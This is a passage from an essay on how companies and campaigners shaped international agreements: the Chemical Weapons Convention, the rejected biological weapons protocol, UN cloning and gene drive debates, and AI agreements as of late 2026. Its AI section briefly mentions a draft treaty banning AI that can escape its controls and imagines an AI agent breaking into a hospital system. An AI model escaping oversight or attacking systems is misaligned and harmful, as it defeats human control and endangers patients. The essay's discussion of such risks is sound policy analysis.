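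The chemical industry campaigned for approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). An appeal by the Federation of American Scientists, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, listed support from the large chemical manufacturers, an association of mostly small ones, the drug industry's association PhRMA, and the Biotechnology Industry Organization. The companies that later resisted biological inspections therefore did not object to international inspectors in general. They supported a treaty that mainly affected chemical plants, much as the seed companies in Clapp's comparison accepted one treaty and fought another depending on which of their businesses was at stake.

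Some businesses opposed the treaty. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* explained that it affected users of chemicals as well as makers, including pen manufacturers and fertiliser producers. At a hearing on April 15, 1997, recorded in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the witnesses against the treaty included the head of the United States Business and Industrial Council and the owner of a California manufacturing company. The president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association spoke for it.

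The large companies had a financial reason to want approval. The treaty was due to take effect on April 29 with or without the United States, and its members would have to restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. The manufacturers warned that these restrictions could cost them as much as $600 million a year in sales.

The Senate approved the treaty on April 24 by 74 votes to 26. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted yes, and eight more Republican no votes would have defeated it. The Senate attached 28 conditions, some of which helped companies directly. One requires the government to get a warrant if a company refuses an inspection, and another bars anyone from sending samples collected in the United States to a foreign laboratory. Senators removed five harsher conditions on the floor, including one that would have kept the United States out until several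 hostile states had joined.

The industry quite plausibly supplied the winning margin, since it gave Republicans a business reason to vote yes. But other factors also favoured the treaty. Dole changed his mind the day before the vote, military leaders supported the treaty, and a week earlier Clinton had announced a reorganisation of the foreign policy agencies that Helms had long wanted.

Business and the armed forces supported the Law of the Sea in 2012, but senators still put it off. One difference from the Chemical Weapons Convention was that senators faced no deadline on the Law of the Sea, whereas chemical exporters knew the date on which delay would start to hurt them.

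### What the biological protocol would have required

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built a large weapons programme, which defectors revealed. A group of government experts studied possible checks in the early 1990s, and negotiations on a protocol began in 1995.

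In April 2001, Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat chairing the talks, offered a compromise text with four main measures, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Governments would declare the facilities most easily diverted to weapons work. They would consult one another about unclear declarations, possibly with a visit to the site. Inspectors would make "transparency visits" to randomly selected facilities to check that declarations were accurate. A country that suspected a violation could request an investigation comparable to a challenge inspection.

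In August 2000, three PhRMA representatives published a joint article with four members of a Federation of American Scientists working group that wanted a strong protocol. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier et al., 2000) reported that both sides supported annual declarations and challenge investigations but disagreed about visits to sites that nobody had accused of a violation. The scientists considered such visits essential, while the industry thought their value didn't outweigh the risk to its secrets and reputation.

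Drug companies had more reason than chemical companies to worry about losing secrets. A microbe can be both a product and the means of making more of it, so a thief might need only a tiny sample. A 1999 bill in Congress stated that a single bacterial strain could account for much of a company's investment, and that losing it during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. Accepting inspections could also help chemical companies put their past in weapons behind them, but vaccine makers had no such past, and a visit from weapons inspectors might make their customers suspicious.

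The draft already contained managed access rules nearly identical to those in the chemical treaty. PhRMA wanted American law to let each site's manager, rather than the government, decide what inspectors could see, and the scientists agreed. That would have protected companies well, but a guilty manager could have used the same power to hide evidence.

Governments tested chemical inspections before they finished the chemical weapons treaty. Spain, for example, reported on a trial challenge inspection in a 1992 Conference on Disarmament paper. Countries including Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and Brazil later ran trial visits at vaccine and drug plants, and generally reported that visitors could learn what a plant was doing without taking away its secrets. These findings are some evidence against the industry's fears, but the governments that ran the trials mostly wanted a biological weapons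 protocol. The plants were also innocent and had agreed to take part, so the trials couldn't show whether inspectors would catch a government that was hiding something.

The 1999 bill also called for trial visits in the United States during and after the negotiations. The visits could have shown whether American companies' secrets would be safe. Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, cited no trial results when he announced his government's decision.

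### Why the United States rejected the protocol

On July 10, 2001, Mahley told a House subcommittee that the new Bush administration was still "grappling with its final decision" (International Information Programs, *U.S. Negotiator Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001). On July 25 he told the other delegations in Geneva that the United States could not support the text even with changes (speech printed in International Information Programs, *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"*, 2001). The talks then collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

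Wasil and colleagues, who looked for lessons for AI agreements, attribute the rejection to "concerns about proprietary information". Mahley did spend several paragraphs on trade secrets. He said that a plant's capacity can reveal the size of a company's market, that the layout of its equipment can reveal why the plant is efficient, and that inspectors might work this out even under managed access. PhRMA had complained of much the same risks.

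But Mahley rejected far more than PhRMA had. If trade secrets had been the main problem, he could have demanded that the other countries drop the transparency visits and keep the declarations and investigations, which the industry accepted. Instead he said that no modification would make the protocol work. European countries also had large drug industries, yet the European Union was among those that expressed disappointment at the American decision, according to Rissanen (2001), in *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision*.

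Mahley gave more attention to the difficulty of finding weapons work. He argued that the chemical treaty was a bad model because economics limits the production of key ingredients to fairly few plants, which are easy to recognise because the chemicals are toxic and corrosive. Inspectors can visit those plants regularly, and an undeclared one is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological facility could do some weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they kept changing.

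If a country had 10,000 such sites, declared 100 of them and received visits at ten, a secret programme placed at random would have one chance in a thousand of being visited. The real chance would be lower, because a government wouldn't choose the site at random. Mahley added that most visits would take place in the countries least likely to cheat. His government had also concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible wouldn't yield reliable information.

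Supporters of the protocol could reply that random visits were meant to stop governments from using large declared plants as cover, and that investigations would deal with the rest, including hidden laboratories. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments".

Both sides could cite Iraq as evidence. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors there had much greater powers than the protocol would have granted, but it still took them until 1995 to make Iraq admit to an offensive biological programme. They did this partly by tracing imports of far more bacterial growth medium than Iraqi hospitals could have needed. Inspections can evidently work, but these had the backing of a Security Council that had just authorised a war.

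Mahley's claims that visits would reveal too little about weapons and too much about business are compatible, despite some tension between them. A competitor who knows the size of a company's fermenter can work out how much of a drug the company can sell, but an inspector with the same information can't tell what the company will grow in the fermenter next month.

The government also wanted to protect its own research. Mahley said the United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks and therefore "more national security equities directly at risk". He thought that declaring all of it would reveal too much, and that any exceptions would help other countries hide weapons work.

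Six weeks later, The New York Times reported on secret American projects that explain some of this concern. In one, officials had built a small germ factory from parts bought on the open market, to see whether terrorists could do the same. Other governments might well have asked whether such work was purely defensive. The project also supports the argument about detection, because it showed how ordinary a weapons programme's equipment could be.

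The change of president best explains the timing. Mahley, who had also represented the Clinton administration in the talks, said the United States had raised these concerns since 1995. Clinton's officials nevertheless kept negotiating, while Bush's gave up within six months of taking office. In December the United States went further and proposed ending the whole negotiating process. Brugger's *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* describes the resulting uproar, which led governments to suspend their review conference until the following year. Officials who objected only to Tóth's text would have had less reason to propose ending the whole process.

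A Democratic president would probably have kept negotiating, but that might not have produced a treaty. Mahley quoted delegations that wanted the final text to drop its references to companies' secrets and to abolish Western export controls on biological equipment. The United States would have been very unlikely to agree to either. A finished protocol would then have needed 67 votes in the Senate, where PhRMA's opposition to visits would have mattered much more than it did in July 2001.

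The documents best support concerns about detection and biodefence as the main reasons for the rejection. The new administration decided when and how bluntly to act on them. The industry's objections strengthened the case, but the government would most likely have rejected this text without them. Mahley's speech defended the decision publicly, so it is weaker evidence than a private paper like the National Security Council's 1982 review of the seabed rules. The speech also can't show whether the government doubted that inspections would work or mainly wanted to keep inspectors away from its own laboratories, because both concerns led to the same decision.

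### Biological verification in 2026

Governments agreed to discuss verification again only in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. The group works by consensus. By February 2026 its members had agreed that the 2027 review conference should create another group, on compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They disagreed about what it should cover. The United States wanted it to focus on the ban on making and keeping biological weapons and the duty to get rid of existing stocks. Other countries wanted it to cover the whole convention, including the promise to share biology for peaceful purposes.

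The members also disagree about whether any checks should be legally binding. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States raised questions about the words "legally binding" in August. By the end of that session, delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5 percent of the group's draft report. But Iran and Russia had objected to its general direction at recent sessions, and the old argument over export controls was still unresolved. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) questioned whether delegates had made enough progress to finish on time.

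The chemical treaty has also had problems. Koblentz reported in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) that Syria used chemical weapons after joining it, and that the United States has stopped funding work to find and destroy such weapons. But the treaty's inspectors already have the right to enter factories. The biological working group's final session runs from December 7 to 11, and even if it succeeds, governments will only have agreed to hold more talks about verification.

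## Did research advocates prevent United Nations bans on cloning and gene drives?

From 2001 to 2005, the Bush administration sought a worldwide ban on human cloning and failed to get one. A small institute run by a Florida lawyer led the effort against the ban, according to Reason's *U.S.-Backed Anti-Cloning Treaty Defeated*. A decade later, researchers who hoped to fight malaria with gene drives, which are genes engineered to spread through a wild population, resisted calls for a UN moratorium, and governments didn't adopt one. The research advocates probably helped defeat both proposals, but they depended on governments that already wanted the research or didn't want to forbid it. Most of the groups that campaigned for the gene drive moratorium were also small, so its defeat doesn't show that small groups usually win.

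### Two kinds of cloning and two treaty plans

Reproductive and therapeutic cloning begin the same way. A scientist removes the nucleus of an egg, replaces it with the nucleus of a body cell, and makes the egg divide. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would then place the embryo in a womb in the hope that a baby would be born. In therapeutic cloning, the scientist grows the embryo in a dish for a few days and then takes stem cells from it, which destroys the embryo. Researchers hoped that these cells would produce tissue that a patient's body wouldn't reject.

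France and Germany began the treaty process in 2001 by proposing a ban on reproductive cloning, and every government said it wanted one. The United States, Costa Rica and many Catholic countries wanted to ban therapeutic cloning as well. They thought it was wrong to create embryos in order to destroy them, and they argued that a laboratory able to make cloned embryos for research could easily supply one to someone who wanted a baby. Arieff reported another reason from Nigeria, whose envoy feared that researchers would treat African women as "easy targets" when they needed billions of embryos.

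By the autumn of 2003, the General Assembly's legal committee had two rival draft mandates, each telling negotiators what kind of treaty to write. Under Costa Rica's text, they would urgently draft a convention against human cloning in general, according to a United Nations summary of the October debate. The United States and 64 other countries supported it, according to the British charity Progress Educational Trust. Under Belgium's text, which had 13 co-sponsors, the treaty would ban reproductive cloning and leave each country to ban, suspend or regulate other forms under its own law, according to UN News (2003).

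### From a one-vote delay to a declaration

The committee never chose between them. On November 6, 2003, Iran, on behalf of the 57-member Organisation of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the subject for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. The Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003) noted that another 17 countries were absent, so attendance may have decided the result.

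The United States had claimed as many as 100 supporters for a total ban. Some of them may have preferred a delay to a fight, since most governments that voted for the motion to delay said such a divisive subject needed consensus. Supporters of the total ban then planned to force a second vote in the full Assembly. To avoid that vote, governments agreed by consensus in December to cut the delay to a year. Adam Thomson, Britain's deputy ambassador, said that Britain would not sign a treaty against therapeutic cloning or take part in negotiating one (Worldwide Religious News' *UN Delays Work on Human Cloning Treaty for a Year*).

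A year later the two sides were still deadlocked. On November 19, 2004, the committee gave up on a treaty and decided to draft a declaration based on an Italian text, which effectively replaced both mandates. The United Nations reported that the committee approved the declaration the following February by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on March 8, 2005, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions (UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005)).

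In the declaration, the Assembly asked governments to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. A government that allowed cloning research could say its research was compatible with both, or ignore the declaration, which isn't binding.

Both sides claimed success. C-Fam had campaigned for the total ban, and its *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms* called the result a "historic pro-life victory". President Bush said the international community had spoken clearly. Bernard Siegel, the lawyer who ran the opposing institute, had already predicted that a declaration would "not chill stem cell research". Siegel was more accurate about the law. But if the research advocates were trying to persuade the world's governments, they failed, since 71 percent of the countries that voted yes or no supported the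 declaration.

### How much credit does Siegel's institute deserve?

Siegel became known in early 2003 when he went to court in Florida over a sect's claim that it had cloned a baby. He then founded the Human Cloning Policy Institute, later renamed the Genetics Policy Institute, with 16 scientists, lawyers and human rights activists. In October 2003 the institute asked the UN to seek a World Court opinion that cloning babies was a crime against humanity (Lucentini, *Group petitions UN on cloning*). On the eve of the November vote, it presented an appeal from leading stem cell scientists in favour of the Belgian text, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research news service.

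The institute's 2004 conference at the UN attracted biotechnology groups and venture capitalists as well as scientists (BioEdge's *Alan Trounson lobbies for therapeutic cloning at UN*). National Review (2004) argued that companies favoured cloned embryos because they could sell products made from them, whereas nobody could patent surgery that used a patient's own cells. The investors no doubt hoped to make money, but a treaty that banned only reproductive cloning would also have suited many researchers who had nothing to sell.

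Larger organisations made the same case. In September 2003, more than 60 national science academies signed a statement calling for a ban on reproductive cloning only. In August 2004 their umbrella body, the InterAcademy Panel, asked them to press their governments again (Pincock, in *Academies lobby on cloning*). American patient groups had been lobbying Congress against a total ban since 2001, with some success. The House of Representatives passed one in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate never did. Siegel also spoke for patients, saying a ban would "destroy the hopes of millions" with diseases such as Alzheimer's and diabetes. If scientists changed any votes, the academies were probably at least as important as a new institute in Florida, because each academy had easier access to its own government.

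The timing weakens the institute's claim, because Britain and Belgium had both decided what they wanted before Siegel wrote to the UN. The British parliament allowed therapeutic cloning in January 2001, and Belgium passed a law permitting it in May 2003. The institute can't have given their diplomats this position, though it may have helped them explain it.

The Islamic states mattered more in November 2003, because they proposed the delay and supplied many of its votes. Iran's envoy said the Islamic states needed more time to study a complex question, according to RFE/RL. They also had reason to avoid taking sides, because Muslim jurists disagreed. Many hold that a fetus acquires its soul weeks or months after conception, which makes research on very early embryos easier to accept, but others objected to cloning of any kind. All the Islamic countries abstained in the committee's February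 2005 vote, according to Times Higher Education's *UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents* (2005). Their abstention is more consistent with wanting to stay out of the dispute than with having been won over by American scientists.

The institute hadn't asked for a delay either. The delay stopped Belgium's text as well as Costa Rica's, although Belgium spoke for the motion, presumably because it expected to lose a direct vote. The world still has no treaty against reproductive cloning. Tauer (2004), in *International Policy Failures*, blamed the governments that insisted on including research cloning in the ban, and argued that the UN should separate the two issues. Research advocates could have accepted a ban on both kinds of cloning, but for them that would have been much worse than no treaty.

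The motion passed by one vote, so any lobbyist who changed one delegate's mind would have decided the outcome, but no public record shows that Siegel did. If the motion had failed, the committee might have approved Costa Rica's mandate, but the resulting treaty would have bound only countries that joined it. Britain had already refused to join, and China, India, Japan, South Korea and Belgium, which voted against the declaration in 2005, would very likely have stayed out too. The research would then have been illegal mainly in countries that were already willing to ban it.

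This case counts against the simple view that powerful states decide. The United States worked for a treaty for years but got a declaration instead. Britain and its allies only had to stay out of a treaty, which they could do without defeating the United States. Domestic politics also changed some votes. Spain spoke against the delay in 2003 but voted against the declaration in 2005, after its conservative government had lost an election. France and Germany, which had started the process together, ended on opposite sides.

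The science turned out to be weaker than the campaign suggested. In February 2004 the South Korean researcher Hwang Woo-suk announced that he had derived stem cells from a cloned human embryo, which seemed to show that therapies were getting closer. Investigators found in January 2006 that the results were fraudulent, but by then researchers no longer faced a treaty.

### How a gene drive spreads

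Most animals have two copies of each gene and pass one, at random, to each of their young. A mosquito with one engineered copy therefore passes it to about half its offspring, and the gene stays rare unless it helps them survive. A gene drive raises that share. In the usual design, the inserted gene makes a molecular cutter that breaks the matching place on the other chromosome. When the cell repairs the break, it copies in the drive, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

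Suppose engineered mosquitoes have been released and 10 percent of the gene copies in the population now carry a drive. Suppose also that the drive always copies itself and does its carriers no harm, and that mosquitoes mate at random. A parent can pass on the ordinary version only if both of its copies are ordinary, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. The drive's share therefore rises to 19 percent in the next generation, then to 34, 57, 81, 97 and 99.9 percent in the five after that. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would still be at about 10 percent.

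Real drives are less reliable, because mutations can produce a version of the gene that the cutter doesn't recognise. But in September 2018 researchers at Imperial College London reported that a drive which makes females sterile had wiped out caged populations of a malaria mosquito within 7 to 11 generations. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, mostly young children in Africa.

The same ability to spread is the main reason for a moratorium. Mosquitoes cross borders, so one country's release could change its neighbours' wildlife without their consent, and nobody knows how to recall a gene drive. The main argument against a moratorium is that banning trial releases would prevent researchers from collecting some of the evidence governments need to judge the risk. With or without a moratorium, governments have to decide on the first release before they have that evidence. Caged experiments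 can reduce the uncertainty but can't reproduce an ecosystem.

### The moratorium proposals of 2016 and 2018

The campaign against gene drives took place mainly in the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty the United States never joined. More than 160 organisations called for a moratorium at its conference in Cancún, Mexico, in December 2016, but few specialised in the subject. *Synthetic Biology and the CBD* (2016), written for that conference by the International Civil Society Working Group on Synthetic Biology, lists the working group's seven members, including the Third World Network and the ETC Group, a small organisation that campaigns on new technologies. Only two of the seven, Friends of the Earth and Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation, were large.

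The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity didn't adopt a moratorium on gene drives. They agreed only that their earlier call for precaution "can also apply" to some organisms containing them. GMWatch (2016), which opposes genetic engineering, counted the warning as progress but complained that the conference had gone backwards on safety oversight.

The moratorium's supporters came closer in 2018. A draft that July included wording that asked governments to refrain from releasing organisms with gene drives, even experimentally, though it was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. In open letters that followed, more than 200 signatories from food and farming movements supported a moratorium, and more than 100 scientists and research organisations opposed one. The final talks took place that November in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt. Two days before they ended, the chair's draft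 already included a call for precaution on gene drives. The next morning, delegates were arguing mainly about whether to single out gene editing, according to Intellectual Property Watch (2018).

In the final decision, published by the Convention on Biological Diversity, governments agreed to consider releasing such organisms only when:

- they have carried out scientifically sound risk assessments, case by case;
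- they have measures in place to avoid or reduce harm, as appropriate;
- they have sought or obtained the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected, where this is appropriate and national law provides for it.

The conditions cover experiments as well as full releases, but phrases such as "as appropriate" leave governments a lot of freedom. The ETC Group said the UN had put the brakes on gene drives, while researchers pointed out that they were still allowed. The wording supports the researchers somewhat better, because a government that assesses the risks and consults the people affected can go ahead. Like the conference's other decisions, this one isn't legally binding, and a moratorium wouldn't have been either.

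The conference works by consensus, so a single government could have blocked a moratorium. Several African governments opposed one, and an African Union panel had recommended investing in the research. These governments had reason to want a new way to fight malaria, but the researchers had also sought their support. Target Malaria, the main research project, worked in Burkina Faso, Mali and Uganda with money from the Gates Foundation, which had also paid to train African regulators. The researchers may therefore be partly responsible for the opposition that prevented a moratorium.

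The ETC Group's earlier victories suggest that those governments were essential. In 2000, under its former name, it helped persuade the same conference to recommend against field tests of "Terminator" seeds, which were engineered so that farmers couldn't replant their harvest. In 2010 it was a leading supporter of a decision to discourage large-scale geoengineering. Seed companies had far more money than malaria researchers do, but hardly any poor country wanted Terminator seeds, and a campaign for a ban could win at the conference when no government cared enough to object.

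### The emails about the online forum

In December 2017 the ETC Group and its allies published more than 1,200 emails, most of them obtained from an American university under public records law. The emails showed that the Gates Foundation had paid Emerging Ag, a public relations firm, $1.6 million for work that included organising researchers for an online forum under the Convention. Governments and organisations nominate experts to the forum, and its discussions inform a smaller expert group that advises negotiators. The firm recruited more than 65 participants, kept in touch with them during the discussion and suggested points to answer. The critics accused the firm of trying to flood a UN process with coordinated views.

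The researchers' side replied that the forum was open to experts of all opinions, that participants wrote under their own names, and that scientists had every right to answer campaigners who were also organised. Much of this is fair. The seven groups in the critics' working group had coordinated openly for years. But other readers couldn't tell that a paid firm had brought many of the participants together, so they may have mistaken an organised campaign for independent agreement.

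The forum seems to have had little effect on the result. The expert group met in Montreal a few days after the emails came out and still concluded that releases might require the free, prior and informed consent of affected communities. Governments cited that conclusion in 2018 when they adopted their conditions. If the researchers had controlled the process, they would hardly have chosen a new consent requirement.

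The Convention's parties also adopted a procedure on conflicts of interest in expert groups in 2018. In the expert group that met in 2026, one member disclosed a patent on gene drive technology, and two others disclosed synthetic biology patents that they didn't consider a conflict. The secretariat decided that none of the disclosed interests prevented members from taking part (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2026). The procedure covers financial and professional interests better than it covers campaigns that recruit people who already share their views.

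### The votes of 2025 and 2026

The International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and conservation groups, took up the question in Abu Dhabi in October 2025. It decides by vote, and a motion needs separate majorities among government and non-governmental members. The members adopted a policy that neither endorses nor rejects synthetic biology, the design and engineering of living things, and calls for case-by-case decisions. A separate motion for a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species failed narrowly, reportedly by one vote. Its supporters did better than they had under the consensus rule, but they still lost in a body made up of conservationists. Some conservationists want to use the technology themselves, for example against invasive rats on islands.

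Debate under the biodiversity convention has moved from a moratorium towards how much governments should do to assess synthetic biology and help poorer countries use it. In 2024 the parties welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drive organisms. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, which Emerging Ag has managed, praised the guidance as science-based. The critics were unhappier with a separate decision that year, which didn't explicitly continue a regular review of new developments. Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2024) called that decision "disappointingly hollow" in *COP16*.

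By August 2026 governments still disagreed about whether the next conference should adopt a plan to build expertise in synthetic biology or only take note of it, and whether to call the plan voluntary. The draft they sent forward, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), had the disputed wording in brackets. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research wanted governments to strengthen and adopt the plan (*CBD SBSTTA 28 Position Paper on Synthetic Biology* (2026)), while the Third World Network accused "commercial and vested interests" of promoting unverified benefits. The conference ended in Yerevan, Armenia, on October 31 with decisions on synthetic biology and on the risk assessment of modified organisms. The Convention's official announcement, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), doesn't mention a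 moratorium.

National governments can still stop the research on their own. In August 2025, Burkina Faso's military government ordered Target Malaria to end its work there, days after the project released modified mosquitoes that did not contain a gene drive. Local and international campaigners had opposed the project for years, though the government was also hostile to many foreign-funded organisations. *Malaria control* (2026), a November explainer from the news service SciDev.Net, described gene drive research as nearing Africa and asked who would control its risks, rules and use.

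## International AI agreements and the groups campaigning over them

As of December 5, 2026, no international agreement limits how powerful an AI system a company may build. Governments have agreed to a general treaty on AI and human rights and set up a UN scientific panel, and the United States and China have promised to keep talking. The campaigners with the most money are large companies and their investors, who spend it mainly on influencing American elections and laws. Most of the small groups want a treaty, unlike the L5 Society and the gene drive researchers, who were trying to stop one.

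### What governments have agreed

The first binding treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and requires parties to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). It sets no limit on a system's size or abilities, and it exempts national defence.

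The treaty's rules apply fully to governments and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each country may either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it has chosen. The United States had wanted to leave private companies out unless a country chose to include them, while the European Union wanted them covered. The compromise reshaped the treaty before it was adopted, but governments made the demand, and there is little public evidence of which companies, if any, asked them to make it.

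Sixteen countries and the European Union signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in the first year, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists later signatures by Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia and Albania. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the European Union ratified the treaty on May 15, 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three from Council of Europe members, and the European Union isn't a member. Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States had signed but not ratified by mid-June. The United States signed under President Biden and is unlikely to ratify under President Trump.

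In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that can discuss non-military uses of AI but not regulate them. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who report on the evidence without telling governments what to do. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

Governments have also held AI summits since 2023. AI100, a long-running Stanford University study, concluded in November 2026 that the summits had brought no progress and that their declarations had no legal force, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported. The study also criticised the United States and China for treating AI as a contest they have to win.

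Talks on autonomous weapons have gone a little further. On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules after 13 years of discussion, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The conference works by consensus, so either country could hold up a treaty there.

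### The talks between Trump and Xi

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York for what China's commerce ministry called the two countries' first dialogue on AI. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

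President Xi Jinping then visited Washington from September 23 to 25. Afterwards each government published its own account. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) both announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, but neither government promised to limit anything. Holland and Brunnstrom's *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives* (2026) reported that the summit left major differences over AI unresolved.

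The two governments used different names for the technology. The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", and the White House said both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese text printed in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers to "AI" throughout. The difference is minor, but it is a reason to be careful with either government's account of what the other accepted.

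The incident channel could still be useful. If an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital system in the other, a quick message might persuade the victims that nobody had ordered an attack. But in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

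Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024, Biden and Xi had stated only that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers far more decisions but is much vaguer, because a human who approved a list of a thousand targets in a minute would count as "involved". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

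### The American government's objections

The Trump administration's most general objection is that international bodies should not control AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against it. Trump told the Assembly that September that his government rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

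The administration also argues that regulation would slow down a valuable technology. Vice President JD Vance made this argument at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and Trump repeated it in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A related argument is about competition with China. Trump wrote in a post on September 14, "Whoever wins AI, wins!", and Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

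Trump also considers new rules unnecessary. In the same post, he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. Ten days later he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice).

But the administration accepts government control of AI in principle. In June 2026, citing national security, it forced Anthropic, a leading American AI company, to cut off foreign access to its most powerful new models. The administration objects mainly to sharing that control with other governments or giving it to an international body. A notification channel with China does neither, so Bessent could propose one in the same week that Trump denounced globalist schemes.

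Trump said that China also wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". He was right that China opposed a slowdown. On September 14 a spokesman for its foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". But China doesn't share Trump's dislike of international institutions. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Xi also said in Washington that AI should always remain under human control.

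### What the draft treaties would require

Researchers and campaigners have written several treaties that would go much further than anything governments are discussing. Three of them show the range:

- Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in 2025. They want to stop the most advanced AI development until it is safe to continue.
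- The British campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. It calls for a 20-year ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
- Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). It would let development continue under audit unless the risks became unacceptable.

| Draft | What it would restrict | Who would enforce it |
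|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Training above a fixed amount of computing, large unmonitored groups of AI chips, and research that leads towards superintelligence | A coalition led by the United States and China, which would track chips and check their use |
| ControlAI | Superintelligence, AI that improves AI, AI that can escape its controls, and large training runs without a licence | National regulators and a new international commission |
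| Scholefield and colleagues | Training above a computing threshold without audits of the model and of the company's security | An international network of AI safety institutes with the power to order a pause |

All three use computing power as a measure because outsiders can count chips more easily than they can judge a model's abilities. The institute's draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, a trillion trillion calculations. Developers would have to declare runs above 10^22 operations and accept monitoring. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, powerful Nvidia chips from 2022, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

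Someone who stayed below the chip limit couldn't easily train a forbidden model in secret. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At the lower rate, sixteen of them would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations but about five years to reach 10^24. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could reach 10^24 in three days.

The limit is strict. OpenAI is thought to have used about 20 times as much computing as the draft allows to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The limit would also become less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get better results from the same computing. The draft therefore also restricts research, which is much harder to check than a data center. The draft's supporters have to argue that the danger justifies controlling what scientists may study, and a government that doubts the danger has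 little reason to agree.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more gradual approach in an essay in September 2026. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, summarise the levels of agreement he described, from the easiest to the hardest:

- a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons;
- tests of new models before release, possibly through a global standards body;
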